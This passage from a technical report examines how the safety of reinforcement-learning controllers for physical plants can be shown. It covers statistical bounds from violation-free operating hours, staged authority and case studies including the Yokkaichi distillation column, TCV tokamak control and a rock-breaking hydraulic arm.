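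A server room might need fewer steps, because the method counts trajectories and each could be a single day. Suppose a day scores 1 if the room breaks its limit at any time and 0 otherwise, and the owner accepts a 1% daily risk. With Dejavu's caps on the weights and on the size of the bets, and the 1.9% error level of the first test, a candidate that has not yet run would pass after about 2,150 days without a violation, or nearly six years. Running the candidate itself would provide the same evidence in about 400 days without a violation, but would put the servers at risk.

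Even six years of data would help only if the other assumptions held, and several are doubtful for a cooling plant. Trajectories must be independent and start from the same distribution of states, but a room that ends one day warm starts the next day warm. The plant's dynamics must also stay the same, yet they change as coils get dirty and owners add servers. Tangri and Calliess acknowledge both problems and describe continuous operation without resets as future work.

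The baseline controller must also choose its commands with some randomness. A PI controller always gives the same command in the same situation, so every other command has probability zero, and calculating its importance weight would require dividing by zero. Ordinary plant records therefore can't be used for this test. Engineers would have to add small random changes to the baseline controller's commands, within bounds already known to be safe.

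Finally, the result limits the expected cost, not the temperature at each step, so Dejavu could correctly approve a policy that rarely overheats the room but does so for a whole day when it happens. A smaller cost budget would exclude such a policy but would require much more data. For slow plants, Dejavu's main value may be how it shares one error budget among many updates. This method also works with other tests that remain valid as data arrive.

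### Increasing authority in stages

A policy must eventually control real equipment. Under staged authority, the owner limits what it can do at first and relaxes those limits as evidence builds up. The owner can restrict the range of commands, as Google did in 2018, or the number of machines, as Zhan and colleagues did when they began with four cooling units.

In the server room, suppose a command of 100 kW would hold the temperature steady, and the policy may reduce it by a limited amount. If the policy always makes the largest reduction, the room warms as follows:

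| Largest permitted reduction | Warming per step | Time from 25 to 27 °C |
|---|---|---|
| 5 kW | 0.1 °C | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| 20 kW | 0.4 °C | 25 minutes |
| 100 kW | 2 °C | 5 minutes |

If the policy can control only 5 kW, an operator has time to notice a problem and end the trial, but once it has full authority, the room depends on automatic protection.

The restriction that makes an early stage safe also makes it less informative. Suppose the feedback rule with K = 50 supplies the basic command and the policy may subtract up to 5 kW. A policy that always subtracts the full amount warms the room by only 0.1 °C in the long run, because the rule adds the cooling back. A policy that would overheat the room on its own can therefore complete this stage without overheating it.

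Each increase in authority is thus a new test. Before it starts, the owner should set a minimum duration, the conditions it must include and the results that would end it. A month of winter operation is weak evidence for granting full authority in summer. For the server room, the conditions should include 130 kW computing jobs, since a policy that hasn't learned to pre-cool can still perform well on an ordinary afternoon. Counts of interventions by the filter and the backup are also better evidence than counts of violations, because interventions happen more often and show problems earlier.

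### What clean operation proves

If violations occur independently at a constant rate of r per hour, the probability of none in T hours is e^(−rT). Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper bound:

r ≤ 3.0/T

Zhan and colleagues' offline-trained policy ran in a data centre for over 2,000 hours without a violation, which gives an upper bound of about 0.0015 violations per hour, or 13 a year. The real rate may be far lower, but this run alone is not enough to show that.

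Showing with 95% confidence that a policy violates operating limits less than 0.00001 times per hour takes about 300,000 hours of testing without a violation, or 34 years. This duration is 3.0 divided by the violation rate. For 99% confidence, the factor rises to 4.6 and the test takes 53 years.

The rate of 0.00001 is the least demanding threshold in IEC 61508, the functional safety standard, which sorts safety functions into four safety integrity levels (SILs), with SIL 1 the lowest. Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, gives the SIL 1 range as at least 0.000001 and less than 0.00001 dangerous failures per hour, for functions that operate continuously or face at least one demand a year. Intertek (2026) reproduces the same range from the standard. There is no SIL 0 (*IEC 61508 Modes of Operation, Bernoulli- and Poisson-Process Modelling*), so a function that cannot meet SIL 1 does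 not qualify as a safety function under the standard.

A policy would not qualify for SIL 1 even after 34 years without a failure. Lundteigen explains that failure rates leave out some kinds of failure, so the levels also include requirements for hardware design, software development and working procedures.

An energy-saving policy does not need a SIL if other equipment provides the protection. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants, still limits the failure rate its owner may assume. According to the safety consultancy Kenexis, a risk analysis may not assume that an ordinary control system fails dangerously less often than once per 100,000 hours. An owner who claims a lower rate has to treat the control loop as a SIL 1 safety controller. The failure-rate bound from 2,000 clean hours is 150 times the minimum rate the analysis may assume.

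Pooling operating hours from many installations shortens the wait. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* gives the example of 10,000 devices that build up about 100 million hours in one year. By the same arithmetic, 34 server rooms could supply 300,000 hours in a year. But if they all run the same policy, a heat wave could expose the same fault in every room at once.

Hours in a single room are not independent either. If the main danger is hot weather and the 2,000 hours included two heat waves, the effective sample size is two. If both heat waves passed without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on the chance of failure in the next one is 78%.

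Updates also make a clean operating record harder to rely on, because an earlier version of the policy produced it. Luo and colleagues' system retrained its neural networks every day, so no version ran for more than about 24 hours. A day without failures supports only the claim that the failure rate is below 0.125 per hour. To rely on operating experience, owners have to freeze the policy or justify applying the old record to the new version.

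Independent protection makes the target much easier to reach because engineers can trigger an interlock deliberately to test it. If it works in 299 realistic tests in a row, they can be 95% confident that it fails less than 1% of the time. The policy then only needs a violation rate below 0.001 per hour to keep the rate of unprotected overheating below 0.00001 per hour. Demonstrating that violation rate takes 3,000 hours without a violation, or about four months. The two results together give only about 90% confidence. The calculation also requires that the policy and the interlock fail independently, and that the tests include the sensor as well as the electronics.

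## Plants that have run under simulator-trained control

Few plant owners have published enough about simulator-trained control for outsiders to judge the results. The most complete industrial record is from a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan. The column's policy learned in a simulator, while the cooling policies from Luo's and Zhan's teams learned from plant records. A fusion experiment and a rock-breaking machine are useful comparisons because they differ from the column in almost every respect.

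### The distillation column in Yokkaichi

The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, by separating it from substances that boil at similar temperatures. It runs on waste heat from earlier stages of production, topped up with steam. The liquid in the column has to stay near a target level because fluctuations harm the product. Rain or snow can disturb the column by suddenly changing the air temperature.

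According to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, much of the process was already automated, but in 2022 operators were still repeatedly adjusting valves at this column. A PID loop controlled the liquid level while operators set two waste-heat valves by hand, Chai (2026) explains in *From Automation to Autonomy*, a talk for the column's control supplier, Yokogawa. Earlier attempts to automate the valves with model predictive control and with hand-written rules had failed.

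Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed the learning algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), in 2018. "Factorial" means that the policy splits a joint decision into one part for each actuator. With ten valves and five possible moves for each, there are almost ten million combinations but only 50 single moves. The algorithm estimates the value of a new state from similar states it has already tried, using a kernel to measure similarity. It also penalizes updates that move far from the previous policy, much as the trust region does in constrained policy optimization. These features let FKDPP learn from little experience. It took 30 to 40 learning cycles for the column according to Chai, and about 30 according to Chemical Processing's *Full-Scale Distillation Control Project Demonstrates Process Autonomy Using Artificial Intelligence*.

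JSR, the chemical company that owned the column at the time, introduced the policy in steps. Yokogawa (2022), a joint release with JSR, describes most of them, and Yokogawa's interview with the plant's staff, *"A world's first" is now routine*, describes the fourth.

1. Engineers built a simulator from the plant's design information and trained the policy in it.
2. They ran the policy on past operating data and checked what it would have done when problems occurred.
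3. They fed it live data and asked veteran operators whether they agreed with its commands.
4. Operators typed the policy's valve settings into the control system themselves.
5. The policy set both valves directly. The existing interlocks stayed active, and staff had a planned response in case the AI malfunctioned.

Direct control began on 17 January 2022, 17 months into the project. The policy ran the valves for 35 days (840 hours), and all the butadiene produced met the standard for shipment. The fourth step had provided stronger evidence than shadow running would have, because the plant responded to the policy's commands while a person could still refuse them.

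According to the staff interview, operators phoned a colleague several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. The release does not mention these calls. The staff say they now feel comfortable with the AI and have learned from its unusual moves. They could stop it at any time and return to ordinary control.

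The policy keeps the liquid within about 5% of its target level, an operating band that the staff would like to narrow to 2%. The hard limits are separate, and the plant's interlocks and emergency shutdown devices enforce them, so the trial did not test whether the policy would stay within those limits on its own.

### Three years of routine use

JSR sold the business in April 2022, and the new owner, ENEOS Materials, formally adopted the control policy a year later. Chai reports three years of full operation by July 2026, through seasonal temperature changes of about 40 °C.

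The best-known result is a 40% cut in steam use compared with manual control. According to a footnote in the joint release by Yokogawa (2023) and ENEOS Materials, the comparison covers only the steam previously used to maintain the liquid level. If that were a quarter of the column's total steam use, the total would have fallen by 10%. The companies do not say in the release how they allowed for differences in weather or production, and they did not alternate the two methods day by day as Luo and colleagues did. A reduction this large probably reflects a real improvement, but its exact size is uncertain.

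The companies' accounts of how well the policy coped with changes to the plant are hard to reconcile. The 2023 release lists as a benefit that the same model stayed in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. According to the interview, however, Yokogawa used data from the policy's own operation to produce a more stable version, which started work in April 2022 after a maintenance shutdown. Chai reports that the model was not changed or tuned after a plant modification, but places this in the second year of operation and also writes that the model "learned new process dynamics". The accounts may refer to different shutdowns. Either way, data from the real column had helped to correct the version that ran for most of the first year, so that version was not purely a product of the simulator.

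Long operation is still valuable evidence. By the rule used for clean operating hours, 840 hours without a violation would give a 95% upper bound of about 31 violations a year, and three years without one would lower the bound to one a year. This calculation assumes that the policy stayed the same and that nobody overlooked a violation.

### Other chemical plants and a standard product

At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several FKDPP policies work together to control acid gas removal. An amine solution absorbs hydrogen sulfide and carbon dioxide from natural gas, and steam then heats the solution so that it releases them and can be reused. As in Yokkaichi, engineers trained the policies in a simulator, evaluated them and connected them to the plant's existing control system and safety functions, according to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*.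 They introduced the policies in three phases, each optimizing additional sections of the unit.

In the first results, Fadhili used 10 to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less power (Cook, 2025). These savings could reduce the safety margin, since a smaller flow of amine can absorb less of a sudden rise in hydrogen sulfide, which is poisonous. A detailed evaluation was still under way when the companies announced the project, so Fadhili is weaker evidence than Yokkaichi for now.

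A different AI system, developed by ENEOS and Preferred Networks, runs part of the ENEOS refinery in Kawasaki. ENEOS (2023) reports that the system has operated a butadiene extraction unit continuously since January 2023, more efficiently than people did. According to ENEOS's *Automatic plant operation by Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, it later began running a crude oil distillation unit with 24 key quantities to control and 930 sensors to monitor, a much larger task than setting two valves. This shows that AI control has spread to large units, but it is evidence for simulator training only if the system learned in a simulator.

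Some owners use simulator-trained models but leave every decision to people. In November 2026, Evonik, a German chemical company, described how it uses such models in separating 1-butene from similar hydrocarbons at its plants in Marl and Antwerp. Engineers first checked a physical simulation against operating data, then used it to generate more than a million scenarios and trained fast AI models on the results. Within seconds, the models can recommend a low-energy operating point that still meets the product specification. Operators see the recommendation on a screen and decide whether to follow it. Steam use per unit of product fell by about 6%.

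The 6% and 40% figures cover different amounts of steam in different processes, so they don't show that direct control saves more than advice. Evonik's plants had also kept a safety margin on product quality, and the models save energy by finding how much of that margin is unnecessary. A person who approves each reduction can refuse one that goes too far.

In February 2023, Yokogawa began selling FKDPP as a service for edge controllers, small computers installed near the equipment. CENTUM, the control system that runs the Yokkaichi column, now includes AI functions as standard. According to Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026), the new version supports AI control, includes an AI estimation function, and went on sale on 19 November 2026.

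This should make it easier to connect a policy to a plant, but most of the work in Yokkaichi was specific to one column. The owner of another plant would still have to build a simulator, test the policy on that plant's records and persuade the operators to use it. Putting AI functions into the control system also makes independent protection more important. CENTUM can run interlocks, but these may share hardware, software and sensors with the policy. It can also work alongside separate emergency shutdown devices, which need not share any of these.

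### Magnetic control of a fusion plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped chamber in which magnetic fields hold a hydrogen plasma at the temperatures needed for nuclear fusion. The plasma can be lost in milliseconds, whereas a distillation column changes slowly. The Tokamak à Configuration Variable (TCV) in Lausanne has 19 control coils that shape the plasma and keep it off the walls. If the plasma is tall and narrow, any small drift up or down grows rapidly unless the coils counteract it.

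Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, trained policies that each read the magnetic sensors and set the voltages of all 19 coils 10,000 times a second. The server room's policy, which makes one decision every five minutes, would need about 35 days to make as many decisions as a tokamak policy makes in one second.

The policies learned in a simulator that calculates how the plasma's current and shape respond to the coil voltages. Some properties of a real plasma, such as its electrical resistance, are hard to know in advance, so their values were drawn at random for each training episode. The simulator also included sensor noise and power supply delays.

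Degrave and colleagues handled limits by ending an episode early if, for example, a coil's current exceeded its maximum, so the policy lost all the reward it could still have earned. They used the same technique to keep the policy away from plasma conditions where they knew the simulator was unreliable. This removes the incentive to exploit known simulator errors, but not unknown ones.

On the TCV tokamak, a conventional controller formed the plasma and handed control to the policy at a set time. The policies needed no tuning on the machine. They produced several plasma shapes, and one policy held two separate plasmas in the chamber at once for 200 milliseconds.

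Persistent errors remained after the transfer, including an offset in the plasma current. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023) set out to reduce them in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*. One remedy was to give the policy the accumulated error as an input, which a PI controller also uses. Shape accuracy improved by up to 65% in simulation, and new experiments on TCV supported the result.

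For another tokamak, DIII-D in San Diego, Seo, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Avoiding fusion plasma tearing instability with deep reinforcement learning*, replaced the physics simulator with a neural network trained on past experiments. The network predicts tearing, an instability that can end a plasma abruptly. Their policy learned from that network to adjust the heating power and the plasma's shape to keep the predicted risk below a threshold, and then did so on the real machine. Because the threshold applies to predicted risk, the protection depends on the network's accuracy.

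A policy on TCV or DIII-D has to work for seconds at most, and losing the plasma there normally ruins one experiment. In a future power plant, the sudden loss of a much larger plasma could damage the walls, and the policy would have to prevent such a loss for months.

### A hydraulic arm for breaking rock

Mines use remotely controlled hydraulic arms to break rocks too large to fall through a steel grate. The arm first has to place a hammer on the rock. In *Data-driven control of hydraulic impact hammers under strict operational and control constraints*, Leiva, Canales and colleagues (2026) automated this movement on a small excavator whose arm has the same joint structure as the mining arms.

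The "strict constraints" in the title are mainly restrictions on equipment. Mine operators do not allow physical modifications to the machines, so the policy receives only the angles of the four joints, with no pressure readings. It must also choose from a few fixed commands for each joint. The arm can respond differently to the same command from the same position, depending on its internal pressures. Leiva and colleagues therefore gave their model a history of recent positions and commands, from which it can partly infer what the sensors don't measure.

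The model was trained on about 68 minutes of a human operator driving the arm and tested on another eight. It simulates a movement by predicting the next position, then using that prediction as the input for the one after. Errors can build up this way, but each movement is short. The policy learned by trial and error on these simulated movements and was then moved to the real arm without adjustment.

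The best policy consistently placed the hammer within 12 cm of its target position and 0.08 radians (about 4.6 degrees) of its target angle. Leiva and colleagues consider this accurate enough to break rocks with the hammer's 4 cm wide chisel. A 12 cm error would be too large if the arm had to stay 10 cm from a wall. They disabled the safety measures for the transfer trials so that the results would reflect the policy alone. Most deployments don't produce such evidence, because plant owners can rarely risk removing the protection.

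The model would be harder to keep accurate in a mine, where breaking rock wears the machines out and maintenance crews often replace actuators and other parts. Each replacement can change how the arm responds, although updating the model would take only an hour of new driving data.

### Why the policies worked

| | Yokkaichi column | TCV plasma | Rock-breaking arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training model | Simulator built from design information | Physics simulator with random parameters | Network fitted to 68 minutes of driving |
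| What the policy commanded | Two valves | 19 coils | Four joints |
| Time under the policy | 35 days, then years | Seconds at most | Single movements |
| Protection outside the policy | Interlocks, emergency shutdown, return to ordinary control | Conventional controller until the handover | Disabled for the transfer trials |
| Who reported it | Supplier and owner | The developers, in *Nature* | University researchers |

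An accurate simulator mattered most on TCV. No person can correct a command in a ten-thousandth of a second, so the policy had to be nearly right from the moment it took over. This was possible because the physics of magnetic fields is well understood. There was no such theory for the rock-breaking arm, but its model came from the same machine that the policy would control.

In Yokkaichi, the simulator only had to be good enough to produce a policy worth testing. Past data, live data and the operators' judgment could then expose its mistakes. Operators also had time to call a colleague and ask for permission to stop the controller, so the plant was not one that would cross a limit within seconds.

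The policy also controlled only two valves, while conventional control ran nearly everything else, so a poor decision would have had a limited effect. Interlocks made the remaining risk acceptable to the owner, but they only stop a process, so the steam savings had to come from the policy.

These explanations overlap, and nobody has separated them by experiment. One such experiment would run two policies, trained in simulators of different accuracy, on the same column. In all three cases, a failure would have had minor consequences. The column had people and interlocks to catch a mistake, losing the plasma would only have ended one experiment, and the arm was a test machine. None of the cases combines fast dynamics, wide control authority and serious consequences of failure.

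Su and colleagues found that safe RL also rarely runs on real power systems, and that the exceptions are mainly low-risk applications such as energy management in buildings. Work on the grid itself remains mostly in simulation.

### Who reports the results

Most of the industrial evidence comes from companies that have an interest in reporting success, because they either sell the technology or decided to use it. Yokogawa sells the algorithm used on the Yokkaichi column, and both joint releases present its use there as a world first. Neither release gives the interlocks' trip levels or the number of times the safety functions acted or an operator stopped the policy. The first states that "basically, no human intervention was required", which leaves open whether any took place.

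Companies rarely publicize failed projects. Chai cites a 2023 survey by the consultancy BCG in which 68% of manufacturers had started to use AI and only 16% had fully met their targets. The survey covers AI in general, and some of those projects were unfinished, but it still suggests that there are many disappointing projects for each one that appears in a trade magazine. Chai's talk also lists AI failures in software, finance and law, including a trading firm's loss of $440 million in 45 minutes. It lists none in a chemical plant, but a supplier's presentation is poor evidence that there have been none.

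Selective publication can exaggerate savings even if every plant reports its measurements honestly. Suppose 100 plants each save 5%, but weather and production changes add a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. If only the plants that measure savings above 10% publish their results, about 16 will publish, and their reported savings will average about 12.6%.

Near misses are even less likely to become public, because they leave no damage to explain. Most of the failures described in detail come from researchers. Xu and Tran's pendulum cart ran off its track, and occupants reported discomfort three times in Mulayim and colleagues' heating trial. Researchers can publish a failed run as a finding, but a plant owner who does so may have to answer to customers, insurers and regulators. The phone calls in Yokkaichi became public only because staff mentioned them in an interview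 about a success.
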